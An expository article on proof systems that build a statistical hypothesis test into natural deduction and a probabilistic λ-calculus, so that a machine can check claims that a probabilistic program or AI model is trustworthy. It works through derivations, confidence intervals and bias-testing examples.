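# Checkable trust for AI outputs: building a statistical test into a proof system

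## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

The strongest assurance that computer science can give about a program is a proof of correctness, which shows that the program returns a specified output for a given input. Many AI systems cannot be proved correct in this way because they may return different outputs for the same input. *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) explains that nobody can say whether a particular execution of such a program will give the correct result, yet its users have firm expectations about how often it should give certain results. Trust in these systems therefore tends to rest on statistics. Someone runs the system many times, compares the counts with what they wanted and writes a report, and other people decide whether to believe it. Logicians around the University of Milan have tried to move that comparison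 into a formal proof system, so that a machine could check the conclusion "this system is trustworthy for this output" much as it checks a line of a mathematical proof.

A firm builds a language model that answers questions, and it wants each answer to have a 0.9 probability of being marked right by a set procedure. In ten runs, the model gets seven answers right. It may be less accurate than the firm wants, or it may have the wanted accuracy and have scored seven by chance. A hospital that is thinking of buying the model did not see these runs. It could make ten runs of its own, but whether it got nine right answers or six, the result would not show that the firm had reasoned badly about its seven. The hospital can instead hope to check how the firm got from its data to its conclusion, and for that it needs the reasoning in a form that makes mistakes visible.

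### Processes, frequencies and tests

A process is a system that someone can run many times and may give a different output each time. In the example, one run means drawing a question at random from a large pool, putting it to the model in a fresh session and marking the answer. The model itself need not be random. *Dating the Model* (2026), a study of how dates hidden in a model's standing instructions affect its test scores, points out that standard language models are, strictly speaking, deterministic functions. Its experiments gave identical outputs across runs when the date was fixed. In practice, outputs still vary because users cannot control the hardware, the numerical precision or the number of requests a server handles together.

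The marking procedure sorts an unlimited number of possible answers into a few output types, here "right" and "wrong". The marker may be a person or a program, and in automated evaluations it is often another language model, according to best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies. "Seven right answers" therefore means seven answers that the marking procedure classified as right.

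A statement about the process describes its runs as a whole and doesn't identify which outputs are bad. For example, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) ran models ten times on the same multiple-choice tests. Each model's overall accuracy barely changed between runs, but models with almost identical accuracy differed widely in how consistently they answered any given question. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, a development lead in airline crew planning, described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

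Three numbers are easy to confuse. The frequency f is the share of observed runs that gave a certain output type, here 7/10, and anyone with the log can compute it exactly. The actual probability p that the process gives a right answer is unknown. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the two, as is usual, by reporting R right answers in N trials as an accuracy of R/N and then asking what true accuracy could lie behind it. The intended probability a, here 0.9, is someone's choice about how the process should behave. A target distribution lists one such choice for each output type, here 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "wrong". The firm wants to know whether p matches a, but it can observe only f.

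To get from f to p it needs an assumption about the runs. They are independent if the result of one does not alter the probabilities of the others. Two independent runs of a model with p = 0.9 are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the second run merely returned a stored copy of the first answer, the figure would be 0.9 and the second run would have taught the firm nothing. For n independent runs with the same p, the probability of exactly k right answers is

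C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways of placing k right answers among n runs. This is the binomial distribution. It fails in quite ordinary circumstances. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss reading tests that ask several questions about one passage: a model finds some passages easier than others, so its marks rise and fall together, and a hundred such marks carry less information than a hundred independent ones.

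A hypothesis test starts from the assumption that the process matches its target, so that p = a. The tester then chooses a tolerance, written ε, or ε(n) where it depends on the number of runs, and the process passes if f differs from a by no more than that amount. The result can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (type I error) occurs when a process that matches its target fails through an unlucky series of runs, and a false pass (type II error) occurs when a process that misses its target passes. A wider tolerance gives fewer false alarms but more false passes, and the tester can reduce both only by increasing the number of runs.

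A confidence interval starts from the observed frequency and collects the values of p under which the data would not be too surprising. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, finds these values directly from the formula above. At the 95 per cent level, it keeps each p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both above 2.5 per cent. Rejecting the target whenever the value a lies outside the interval is a hypothesis test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

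The 95 per cent describes how often the method works over repeated use. If many people repeated the whole exercise on fresh data, about 95 in 100 of their intervals (at least that many with the exact method) would contain the true p. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread the figure as the probability that p lies in the one interval they have computed. They also explain why the approximation in most textbooks works badly for small samples. When every answer in a short test is right, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never err. They prefer other methods to the exact interval, which they find wider than necessary.

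### Derivations, and why checking one is easier than finding one

A derivation system is a fixed set of rules by which some statements follow from others. Logicians also call it an inference system, and there "inference" means drawing conclusions; it has nothing to do with the software that runs a trained model. One family of such systems, natural deduction, goes back to Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski in 1934. In Gentzen's layout, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes, a proof is a tree with its assumptions at the leaves and its conclusion at the root. A single step looks like this:

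```
A        A → B
--------------   (→-elimination)
      B
```

For example, A could be "the log is complete" and B could be "the marking procedure marked seven of the ten answers correct". From A and "if A then B", written A → B, the rule lets us conclude B. A machine can check this step without interpreting the formulas. It finds an arrow in one of the formulas above the line, then checks that the part to the left of the arrow matches the other formula above the line and that the part to the right matches the formula below it.

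Perhaps nobody has shown that the log is complete. In that case A remains an assumption, and the result is the judgement

A, A → B ⊢ B,

with the assumptions to the left of the sign ⊢ and the derived statement to the right. A companion rule, →-introduction, lets the reasoner who has reached B under the assumption A assert "if A then B" and stop assuming A. Whichever way the proof goes, the completeness of the log stays in view: it is either an assumption or the condition in an if-then statement. A report in ordinary prose can drop it between two paragraphs.

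Finding a derivation is hard because many rules apply at each stage and most of them do not lead to the conclusion. The search for the right intermediate statements has no fixed length. The checker receives the finished tree and makes one small comparison per step, so it can be a short program. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) describes the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn's proposal that the checking code should be short enough for a person to inspect by hand, and gives the 430-line core of the proof assistant HOL Light as an example. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, covers only tools that produce proof objects that a small core program, the kernel, can verify.

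With such a kernel, it no longer matters much who found the proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware design project that relied on AI-written proofs, none of which a human reviewed. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean checked each one, so the human only had to confirm that the proof had checked and that the statement it proved was the intended one. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that such a proof is only as good as the kernel. Proving a kernel correct is laborious because it requires many prior results about the system whose proofs the kernel checks, as *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) explains.

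A certificate is a finished derivation that one party hands to another. Formal checking is meant to let the hospital rule out a faulty step without redoing the firm's work or relying on the firm's competence. Spelling out every assumption may take a lot of work, and people may trust a badly chosen statement when only its derivation deserves that trust.

### Three places for a statistical test

At present, the test is mostly run outside any formal system. The firm computes a score, perhaps with an interval, and puts it in a report. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute, notes that such an analysis may rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misestimate the uncertainty. A score may describe performance on the fixed list of questions the model was given, or on the wider population of similar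 questions they were drawn from, and the two require different calculations. Unless the firm states in the report which one it means, the hospital cannot tell from the score.

A formal derivation can also take the outcome of a test as a premise. The firm runs the test with its usual software and writes down "the model passed" as the first line. It then applies the rules to reach further conclusions, for instance that a model may draft discharge letters if it has passed and a clinician supervises it. A machine can check every line except the first, so the derivation would look just as correct if the firm had miscounted or picked its tolerance after seeing the score.

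Alternatively, the test can be a rule of the system. Its premises then state the intended probability, the number of runs and the observed frequency. A side condition requires the gap between the probability and the frequency to lie within the tolerance, and the conclusion is a new judgement on which other rules can build. The checker makes the comparison itself, so it rejects any verdict that contradicts the stated numbers. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2025) aims to make trustworthiness checkable in this sense, and its system, TPTND (Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction), has a rule of this kind.

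Comparing two numbers hardly requires a logic, and D'Asaro and colleagues grant that their rule resembles ordinary statistical inference. They claim the gain comes from joining it to automated deduction, which makes it possible to prove which further steps preserve the verdict. So the case for the rule depends largely on what happens to a verdict after someone derives it. The rule still takes the seven right answers as a premise, and comparing numbers cannot establish that the runs were independent.

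*Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (2022) develops belief Hoare logic, a close relative of TPTND. A Hoare logic reasons about a program by stating what must hold before it runs and what will hold afterwards. Here the program is a hypothesis test. Before it runs, the test's requirements must be met, the analyst must consider the hypothesis possible, and the record of earlier tests must be explicit (in the simplest case, there are none). Afterwards, the analyst has a belief with an error level such as 0.05, but not knowledge, because the test can give a wrong result. *StatWhy* (2024) turns the logic into a working tool. The logic's conclusions are about what an analyst may believe about a hypothesis after using a test properly, whereas the conclusion of TPTND's rule is about the process.

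### Trust and trustworthiness

TPTND calls that conclusion Trust, a word philosophers would object to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude towards someone we hope will be trustworthy, while trustworthiness is a property of that person. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that psychologists make the same distinction, and adds that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. For example, the hospital might sensibly trust the model with discharge letters but not with drug doses.

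*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it is capable of keeping that contract, and observes that people may trust a model that cannot keep it and fail to trust one that can. It counts trust as warranted if a change in the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. For example, if the contract is "right with probability 0.9" and the hospital's confidence would stay the same even if the model's accuracy fell to 0.6, that confidence is unwarranted even while the model is good. A statistical test can make trust depend on trustworthiness, because a fall in p will tend to show in f once there are enough runs.

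It cannot make the link perfect. According to the encyclopedia, trust is justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the trusted person is in fact trustworthy, so it may be justified without being well-grounded. In a false pass, the statistical version of this case, the runs were genuine and the tester weighed them properly, but the process does not meet its target.

Much philosophical writing on trust concerns motives such as goodwill. An alarm clock that fails can disappoint its owner but not betray her, so many philosophers hold that relying on a clock is not trust. A count of right answers doesn't measure motives and can support only a claim of reliability, which is all the Milan calculi are meant to establish. Genco and Primiero confine themselves to trustworthiness because, they say, nobody has settled what trust in non-sentient agents would be, but for simplicity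 they use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. D'Asaro and colleagues similarly name their verdicts Trust and UTrust.

The merging does little harm as long as the verdict and the property are kept separate, but the TPTND paper does not always do this. It says that a coin-tossing process should count as trustworthy if the share of heads approaches 0.5 as the number of tosses grows without limit, "and in particular" when the observed frequency lies within a confidence interval. The first condition is about the coin, but the second is about one finite series of tosses, so a fair coin can fail it and a biased coin can meet it.

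## A proof calculus with a rule for trust

The notation in the TPTND paper distinguishes a coin from a series of tosses, though its prose may blur the two. A statement in the calculus can give an assumed probability, the frequency expected over n runs if that assumption holds, or an observed frequency. D'Asaro and colleagues write each of these as a name, a colon and a type, as in typed programming languages, where `3 : Natural` means that 3 is a natural number. Here the types are output types, so if m is the firm's model, `m : right` means that one run of m gave a right answer.

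| Kind of statement | General form | For the firm's model |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical probability | `x : α_a` | `x : right_0.9` (an answer has probability 0.9 of being right) |
| Expected probability over n runs | `t_n : α_~a` | `m_10 : right_~0.9` (ten runs should give right answers with frequency 0.9) |
| Observed frequency | `t_n : α_f` | `m_10 : right_7/10` (seven of ten runs gave right answers) |

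The letter x is a random variable for an output nobody has observed yet, and t and m name processes. The subscript on a process is the number of runs, and the subscript on a type is a probability or a frequency. The tilde above the number distinguishes an expected 0.9 from a measured one and has no effect on the arithmetic.

### Contexts and the unknown distribution

A full judgement also has a context to the left of the sign ⊢. In the earlier example, the context held ordinary assumptions such as the completeness of the log. In TPTND, it holds assumed probabilities, so a context amounts to a probability distribution. The firm's target is the context

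Γ = {x : right_0.9, x : wrong_0.1},

and the judgement `Γ ⊢ m_10 : right_~0.9` means that ten runs of m should give right answers with frequency 0.9, provided that Γ describes m. Contexts can express conditional probabilities too. `x : α ⊢ y : β_0.1` means that y gives β with probability 0.1 if x has given α, which a textbook would write as P(Y = β | X = α) = 0.1.

Contexts have their own construction rules. The firm starts from an empty list and adds one entry at a time with the rule *extend*, which requires the probabilities to sum to no more than 1. It can add 0.9 for "right" and then 0.1 for "wrong". If it then added 0.05 for "refused to answer", a checker would reject the target because the sum would be 1.05.

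This works for a target, which somebody chooses. The actual probabilities of m are another matter, since even the firm can only estimate them from tests. The rule *unknown* covers such cases. Its premises list the valid output types, and its conclusion is a context that gives each type the whole range of possible probabilities:

Δ = {x_m : right_[0,1], x_m : wrong_[0,1]}.

The subscript on x_m ties this variable to process m. Such a context is little use for calculation, because adding or multiplying a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1 gives no definite result. D'Asaro and colleagues therefore forbid ordinary deductions from it. They allow it when someone records runs, in the trust rules, and in one structural rule, contraction.

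Underneath the notation is a simple model of what it means to run a process. Each process has a list of output types whose probabilities sum to 1, and each run adds one output to a growing record. For a coin v that lands heads two times in three, the paper writes

```
L  ↦_2/3  L, v : heads
L  ↦_1/3  L, v : tails
```

where L is everything on record so far. The same two probabilities apply whatever L contains, so independence between runs is part of the definition of a process. A chatbot that carries memories from one session to the next does not fit the definition, because its next answer may depend on what is already in L. The paper also treats any two differently named processes as independent of each other.

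### Recording runs and combining outputs

The rule *experiment* enters the output of a single run, for example `Δ ⊢ m¹ : right`, where the superscript is the number of the run. *Sampling* takes n such lines and concludes the frequency of one output type, which is the number of lines with that type divided by n. *Update* pools a sample of n runs and a sample of k runs of the same process. If their frequencies are f and f′, the pooled frequency is the weighted average

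f × n/(n + k) + f′ × k/(n + k).

In D'Asaro and colleagues' example, a die shows a 1 in two of its first four throws and in one of the next four. The pooled frequency is 1/2 × 4/8 + 1/4 × 4/8 = 3/8, the same as for one sample of eight. The rule *expectation* can be applied without running the process. From the assumption that a process gives α with probability a, it lets us infer that the expected probability of α over n runs is also a.

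Other rules combine output types:

- **Or.** The probabilities of two exclusive outputs of one process add up, so a fair die has an expected probability of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of showing a 1 or a 3.
- **And.** The probabilities of outputs from two independent processes multiply. If one die shows a 1 with probability 2/3 and another shows a 2 with probability 1/6, the pair has an expected probability of 1/9, and it does turn up twice in the 18 double throws that the paper lists.
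- **Dependence.** The probability of a condition multiplies the probability of an output given that condition. If a coin lands heads half the time, and a second coin then lands tails in 45 per cent of those cases, the expected share of throws with both results is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

In ordinary natural deduction, a conclusion that follows from some assumptions still follows if we add another, but adding an assumption can change a probability. For example, a model that is right nine times in ten may do much worse once we assume that the question is about medieval law. TPTND's weakening rule therefore allows new assumptions in a context only if they are independent of those already there.

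The rules also leave out some correct calculations. In one of the paper's examples, process A outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Process C outputs 0 whenever A does, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it outputs 0 with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. D'Asaro and colleagues get this figure by adding numbers from two derivations by hand, and they point out that the calculus cannot derive it. Calculating a model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on easy and hard questions requires the same kind of sum.

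Two rules for Bayesian updating start from a list of hypotheses with prior probabilities and use a sample to revise those probabilities. Suppose that, before seeing the firm's data, the hospital thinks the model's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.6, with equal probability. The likelihood of the ten results is 0.9^7 × 0.1^3 if the accuracy is 0.9 and 0.6^7 × 0.4^3 if it is 0.6. The second likelihood is nearly four times the first, so the probability that the accuracy is 0.9 falls from 0.5 to about 0.21. The trust rules don't use priors or rival hypotheses, and they can give a favourable verdict on the same ten runs.

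### The four trust rules

Natural deduction normally gives a logical sign an introduction rule, for deriving statements that contain the sign, and an elimination rule, for drawing conclusions from them. Trust has such a pair, IT and ET. Its denial, UTrust, has another, IUT and EUT. The preprint of the paper sets them out as follows:

```
Γ ⊢ x : α_a      Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f      |a − f| ≤ ε(n)
---------------------------------------------------   (IT)
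            Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)

              Γ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)
---------------------------------------------------   (ET)
  Γ, x_u : α_[a − ε(n), a + ε(n)] ⊢ u_n : α_f

Γ ⊢ x : α_a      Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f      |a − f| > ε(n)
---------------------------------------------------   (IUT)
            Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(u_n : α_f)

              Γ ⊢ UTrust(u_n : α_f)
---------------------------------------------------   (EUT)
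Γ, x_u : α_[0,1] − [a − ε(n), a + ε(n)] ⊢ u_n : α_f
```

IT lets the tester conclude Trust if a, from the target Γ, and f, from n runs of the process u, differ by no more than ε(n). IUT has the same premises and gives the opposite verdict when the gap is larger. The calculus has no verdict for "too little evidence", so once the tolerance is fixed, even a sample of two or three runs leads to one verdict or the other.

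The expression inside the brackets, `u_n : α_f`, specifies the process, the number of runs, one output type and its frequency, so the verdict applies only to one sample and one output type. A tester checking a die against a complete target distribution needs a separate derivation for each face.

The tolerance does not appear in the conclusion. The hospital can read the intended probability from Γ and the result from the brackets, but `Trust(u_n : α_f)` looks the same whether the firm allowed a gap of 0.05 or 0.5. To know how strict the test was, the hospital needs the whole derivation or a prior agreement about ε(n). D'Asaro and colleagues leave the tolerance to the application, and in most of their examples they take it from a 95 per cent confidence interval.

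The elimination rules turn a verdict back into a plain statement about the sample and add a range of probabilities to the context. After Trust, this range runs from a − ε(n) to a + ε(n). After UTrust, it is everything between 0 and 1 outside those limits. If the firm had fixed the tolerance for ten runs at 0.25, the range would run from 0.65 to 1, since no probability can exceed 1.

This range is centred on the target the firm chose, so it does not estimate the model's accuracy. Nine right answers in the ten runs instead of seven would not move it. The exact binomial interval for seven right answers out of ten is 0.35 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with an accuracy of 0.5, which the range excludes. In the notation, the range stands to the left of ⊢, which makes it an assumption for later steps, not a claim that the accuracy lies within it. The contraction rule can then pick a single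 value from the range.

### Why the process can be a black box

IT allows the target and the process to have different distributions as their contexts. The rule uses only two facts about the process, n and f, which anyone who can run the process and mark its outputs can supply. So Δ may be the unknown distribution, and u may be a commercial product whose code the tester has never seen.

The target a has to be explicit. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, the gap |a − f| would have no definite value, and a tester who chose a after seeing f could set the two equal and pass every process. A hospital that has not decided how often a model should be right can use TPTND to record how often it was right, but cannot derive either verdict.

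### The running example as a derivation

The firm can now write out its reasoning in full. Its model gave seven right answers in ten runs, with the wrong ones in, say, runs 3, 6 and 9.

```
 1  {} :: distribution                                        base
 2  {x : right_0.9} :: distribution                           extend, 1
 3  {x : right_0.9, x : wrong_0.1} :: distribution            extend, 2  (= Γ)
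 4  Γ ⊢ x : right_0.9                                         identity, 3
 5  {x_m : right_[0,1], x_m : wrong_[0,1]} :: distribution    unknown    (= Δ)
 6  Δ ⊢ m¹  : right                                           experiment
 7  Δ ⊢ m²  : right                                           experiment
 8  Δ ⊢ m³  : wrong                                           experiment
 9  Δ ⊢ m⁴  : right                                           experiment
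10  Δ ⊢ m⁵  : right                                           experiment
11  Δ ⊢ m⁶  : wrong                                           experiment
12  Δ ⊢ m⁷  : right                                           experiment
13  Δ ⊢ m⁸  : right                                           experiment
14  Δ ⊢ m⁹  : wrong                                           experiment
15  Δ ⊢ m¹⁰ : right                                           experiment
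16  Δ ⊢ m_10 : right_7/10                                     sampling, 6–15
17  Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(m_10 : right_7/10)                           IT, 4, 16
    side condition: 0.9 lies in [0.35, 0.93]
```

Lines 1 to 3 build the target, and line 4 copies the intended probability from it using the identity rule, which repeats an entry of the context. Line 5 records that nothing is known about the model's own probabilities. The ten marks follow, then the count and the verdict. With six right answers instead of seven, the interval would have ended at 0.88, and the firm would have had to write UTrust on line 17.

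D'Asaro and colleagues state the side condition of IT with a tolerance that depends only on the number of runs, n, but in their worked examples they check whether the intended probability lies in an interval around the observed frequency, f. The exact interval depends on both f and n and is lopsided. For seven in ten runs, it reaches 0.23 above the frequency and 0.35 below it. The firm's gap is only 0.2, so it passes under either version if it uses the upper distance as its tolerance. But a programmer writing a checker for these examples would have to code the condition as membership of an interval, or make the tolerance depend on f too.

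Such a checker only has to add two numbers for the target, count the "right" lines among lines 6 to 15 and recalculate the interval. If the firm had written 8/10 on line 16, the checker would reject that line. But it can't verify lines 6 to 15 themselves by calculation, so a firm that replaced a wrong answer with a right one from another session could produce a derivation that passes every check.

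### A die and a shortlist

The paper's first full example of a verdict concerns a die u of unknown bias. The question is whether it is safe to use in a betting game. The target gives each face a probability of 1/6, and the die shows a 5 in five of ten throws. D'Asaro and colleagues use the exact 95 per cent interval for five in ten, which runs from 0.19 to 0.81. Since 1/6 is about 0.17, it falls just below the interval, and IUT gives

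`Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(u_10 : 5_1/2)`.

The intended probability and the frequency differ by 1/3, which seems large for a die. But the intended probability is only 0.02 below the lower end of the interval, and twenty more throws are enough to reverse the verdict.

Their other example is closer to the AI systems that motivate the calculus. Somebody wants to know whether a company's closed-source software for shortlisting CVs has a gender bias. Each output is one of four types, male or female and shortlisted or not. The target is the gender distribution of the Italian population, and the tolerance again comes from a 95 per cent interval. If the software passes, the derivation is what D'Asaro and colleagues call "a certificate in the form of a natural deduction proof".

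According to the paper, a sample of ten CVs leads to UTrust if it contains fewer than two women or more than nine. A sample of 30 does so if it contains fewer than 10 or more than 21, so a result of seven women fails. If the target for women is about 0.51, exact intervals reproduce all of these limits except the upper one for ten CVs. That limit seems to be a slip, because the exact interval for nine women out of ten begins at 0.555, so nine would already be too many.

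The preprint by D'Asaro and colleagues also shows the derivation for a population in which 70 per cent are women. Three women out of ten then give UTrust, although the same three would pass against the Italian target. The derivation is short because "female" is its only output type, and the numbers make sense if each run is one place on the shortlist. If the runs were all applications, including the rejected ones, the frequency of "female, shortlisted" would depend on how many people the software turned down. An even-handed program that shortlisted a tenth of all applicants would give a frequency of about 0.05 and fail by a wide margin. The tester has to decide what counts as a run before starting the derivation, and also whether the population is the right comparison.

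### Where the calculus comes from

Early work in this line treated trust as a relation between agents or pieces of software and used no statistics. TPTND descends from (un)SecureND, a family of logics in which trust is an explicit operator of a proof system. Researchers have used those logics to manage software, model a reputation protocol for networks of vehicles and assess the trustworthiness of online sources. D'Asaro and colleagues describe TPTND as the probabilistic extension of a small fragment of (un)SecureND in which negating trust amounts to distrust.

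D'Asaro and Primiero presented a first version in 2021 at a workshop on trust in agent societies. They expanded it in a 2022 preprint with the same title as the later article. In the preprint's coin example, a process counted as trustworthy if the share of heads approached 0.5 as the number of runs increased. That passage did not mention a confidence interval. Genco then joined as an author. The 2025 journal version adds the interval to the passage. It also adds the model of how processes run and new theorems based on that model.

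Some earlier proof systems with probabilities attach them to the step from assumptions to conclusion, so that a judgement means "the probability that this follows lies between a and b". TPTND instead attaches probabilities to output types and includes the number of runs in its syntax. Its trust rule needs both, since a frequency of 0.7 is weaker evidence after ten runs than after a thousand.

The distance |a − f| is a choice, and other distances would fit the same kind of rule. Primiero and D'Asaro (2022), in *Proof-checking bias in labeling methods*, adapted the calculus to programs that assign labels to data. In their version, TPTND-KL, data points take the place of processes, labels take the place of output types, and a Bias operator replaces Trust. They measure the distance between the observed distribution Δ and a fair reference distribution Γ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

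D(Δ ‖ Γ) = Σ Δ(label) × log₂(Δ(label) / Γ(label)).

The sum runs over all labels, so one derivation covers the whole distribution. The sum is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If it exceeds a threshold, the tester may conclude that the labelling is biased.

In their example, one third of the reference population is male. A classifier labels 60 of 140 data points male, a share of 3/7, and the divergence is about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.2, any share of men between 0.11 and 0.59 is acceptable, so the classifier passes easily. The same data would fail the kind of test that TPTND uses for its die, because the exact 95 per cent interval for 60 out of 140 begins above 0.34 and so excludes one third. The results differ because the bias rule checks whether the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, whatever the sample size, while the interval checks whether the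 gap is larger than chance would readily explain.

Primiero and D'Asaro call their example somewhat simplistic and would like a less arbitrary way to set the threshold. They also note that the method only compares outcomes with a reference distribution, so it doesn't address other definitions of fairness, and that it assumes a finite set of labels. TPTND makes the same assumption about labels, which is why the firm needs its marking procedure.

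### What the authors claim for it

D'Asaro and colleagues say that the main advantage of TPTND is to make trustworthiness checkable, but the implementation they report, in the proof assistant Coq, is for the deterministic version of (un)SecureND. They plan a Coq verification protocol for TPTND, built on the program-level calculus of Genco and Primiero and an existing library for probabilistic reasoning. They also plan to add imprecise probabilities and a variant for testers who can perform only a limited number of runs, and they cite a separate relational semantics for the system. The rules are definite enough for someone to write a checker, as the derivation for the firm's model suggests, but the paper does not supply one.

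Such a checker would verify a description of tests, because TPTND doesn't run anything. Genco and Primiero call TPTND a high-level, descriptive system, where the analyst assumes a possibly incomplete account of how a process behaves and reasons from it. Their own calculus extracts that account while the program runs.

The authors also claim, in a theorem, that some further operations preserve trustworthiness, including pairing two processes. They note that "or" is not among them, because two small gaps can add up to a larger one.

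## The same test as an operation in a running program

A TPTND derivation starts from marks already collected. Genco and Primiero's 2023 calculus includes the process itself, so a single program can run the test and compute its verdict.

It extends the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language from the 1930s whose programs, called terms, consist of functions and their inputs. The term `λx.t` is a function that takes an input x and returns t. To run a program is to rewrite it step by step: `(λx. x + 1) 3` becomes `3 + 1`, because 3 takes the place of x. A finished output, which needs no more rewriting, is a value. Genco and Primiero add three operations:

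- A choice `{p₁t₁, …, pₙtₙ}` turns into one of the terms listed, each with its stated probability. `{½h, ½t}` is a fair coin.
- An experiment `↻_n t` makes n copies of the program t and puts them in a list, where they run one after another.
- `Trust?` takes the finished list, works out the frequency of each output type and compares the frequencies with a target distribution. It returns True if they are within the tolerance and False if they are not.

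### Four tosses of a coin

Write c for the fair coin `{½h, ½t}`, and H and T for the types of its two outputs. One of Genco and Primiero's examples tests it with four tosses and a tolerance of ¼:

```
Trust? (↻_4 c) : Bool(½H, ½T)(¼)
```

The type of the answer stands to the right of the colon. Bool is the usual name for a type whose only values are True and False, and here it carries the target and the tolerance with it. One possible run goes like this:

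```
Trust? (↻_4 c)
  ↦_1     Trust? ⟨c, c, c, c⟩     copy the coin
  ↦_1/2   Trust? ⟨h, c, c, c⟩     first toss
  ↦_1/2   Trust? ⟨h, t, c, c⟩     second toss
  ↦_1/2   Trust? ⟨h, t, h, c⟩     third toss
  ↦_1/2   Trust? ⟨h, t, h, h⟩     fourth toss
  ↦_1     True                    because |3/4 − 1/2| ≤ 1/4
```

The number under each arrow is the probability of that step. Only the tosses are random, not the copying or comparing. The test returns False only for four heads or four tails, which are 2 of the 16 equally likely sequences of tosses, so it returns True with probability 14/16, or 0.875.

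The order of the steps matters. Many programming languages evaluate an input before passing it to a function. The program would then toss the coin once and copy the result, say heads, four times. The list would look like four tosses but contain the information of one, as when a model returns a stored answer to a repeated question. Genco and Primiero therefore use a "call-by-name" order, which passes the program unevaluated, so that each copy makes its own random choices.

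When there are several output types, `Trust?` uses the largest gap for any one of them. Genco and Primiero call this the total variation distance, but that name usually refers to the largest gap for any set of outputs, which can be bigger. If a die shows each even face 13 times and each odd face 7 times in 60 throws, every face is exactly 0.05 away from its target of 1/6. The die therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.05, even though 65 per cent of the throws came up even.

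The tester can catch this in the calculus by testing for even and odd numbers instead. The calculus has a subtype relation, written `2 <: even`, which lets an output of one type count as an output of a broader one. With the target (½ even, ½ odd), the gap for the same 60 throws is 0.15 and the die fails. The subtype relation does part of the job of a marking procedure, but somebody has to declare it. It would not help the firm decide whether a new free-text answer is right.

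### What the type and the theorems guarantee

If the firm applied `Trust?` to its ten answers with a tolerance of 0.2, it would get

`True : Bool(0.9 right, 0.1 wrong)(0.2)`.

The hospital can read the target and the tolerance from this line, whereas the TPTND verdict `Trust(m_10 : right_7/10)` leaves out the tolerance. But the TPTND verdict shows that there were ten runs and seven right answers. The line above shows neither number, so the hospital can't tell from it whether a pass came after ten runs or ten thousand.

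The programmer can choose any target and tolerance, but the typing rules check that `Trust?` receives the results of an experiment. A machine would therefore reject a program that applies it to a single answer. Both True and False have the type `Bool(0.9 right, 0.1 wrong)(0.2)`, so a well-typed program can still fail its test.

Genco and Primiero prove three standard properties of programming languages for their calculus:

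- *Subject reduction* means that a step never takes a program outside its type. A die of type "1 or 2 or … or 6" may become a 3, whose type is a subtype of the original. For a test, the target and the tolerance in the type stay the same from the first step to the verdict.
- *Progress* means that a well-typed program with no missing inputs is either a value or can take another step, so it never gets stuck halfway.
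- *Termination* means that the steps come to an end.

Together, these properties guarantee that every complete, well-typed test returns True or False, but the answer can still be wrong. If a fair coin happens to land heads four times, the test returns False even though every step is valid.

Guaranteed termination also limits the calculus, which cannot describe a program that might run forever, such as a service that keeps querying a model for a better answer until one is acceptable. Genco and Primiero point out that some other probabilistic calculi allow recursive definitions and infinite data structures, which theirs does not.

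### Confidence and the limit result

A single verdict depends on chance, so Genco and Primiero define a static notion of confidence to describe how a program would do on the test in general. It is based on the program's text rather than on a run. They draw a tree with the program at its root and a branch for each random choice. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the output at its end, and if several paths lead to the same output, their probabilities are added.

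This method gives the probability that process C from D'Asaro and colleagues outputs 0, which is 0.75. They could obtain this result only by adding numbers outside TPTND. As a term, C is `{½ 0, ½ {½ 0, ½ 1}}`, and two paths lead to 0, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 0.75.

The same calculation applies to a whole test. The *confidence* of a program t with respect to a target P is the function f for which f(n) is the probability that `Trust?` returns True after n runs of t. The tolerance is fixed at 1/20. For a fair coin and a fair target, f(10) is about 0.25, f(100) is about 0.73 and f(1000) is above 0.99.

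Genco and Primiero chose 1/20 because 0.05 is a standard significance level in statistics. But a significance level is a false-alarm rate, and their 0.05 is a distance between a frequency and a probability. With a tolerance of 0.05, the false-alarm rate can be far from 0.05. For the coin, it is about 27 per cent after 100 tosses and well below 1 per cent after 1,000.

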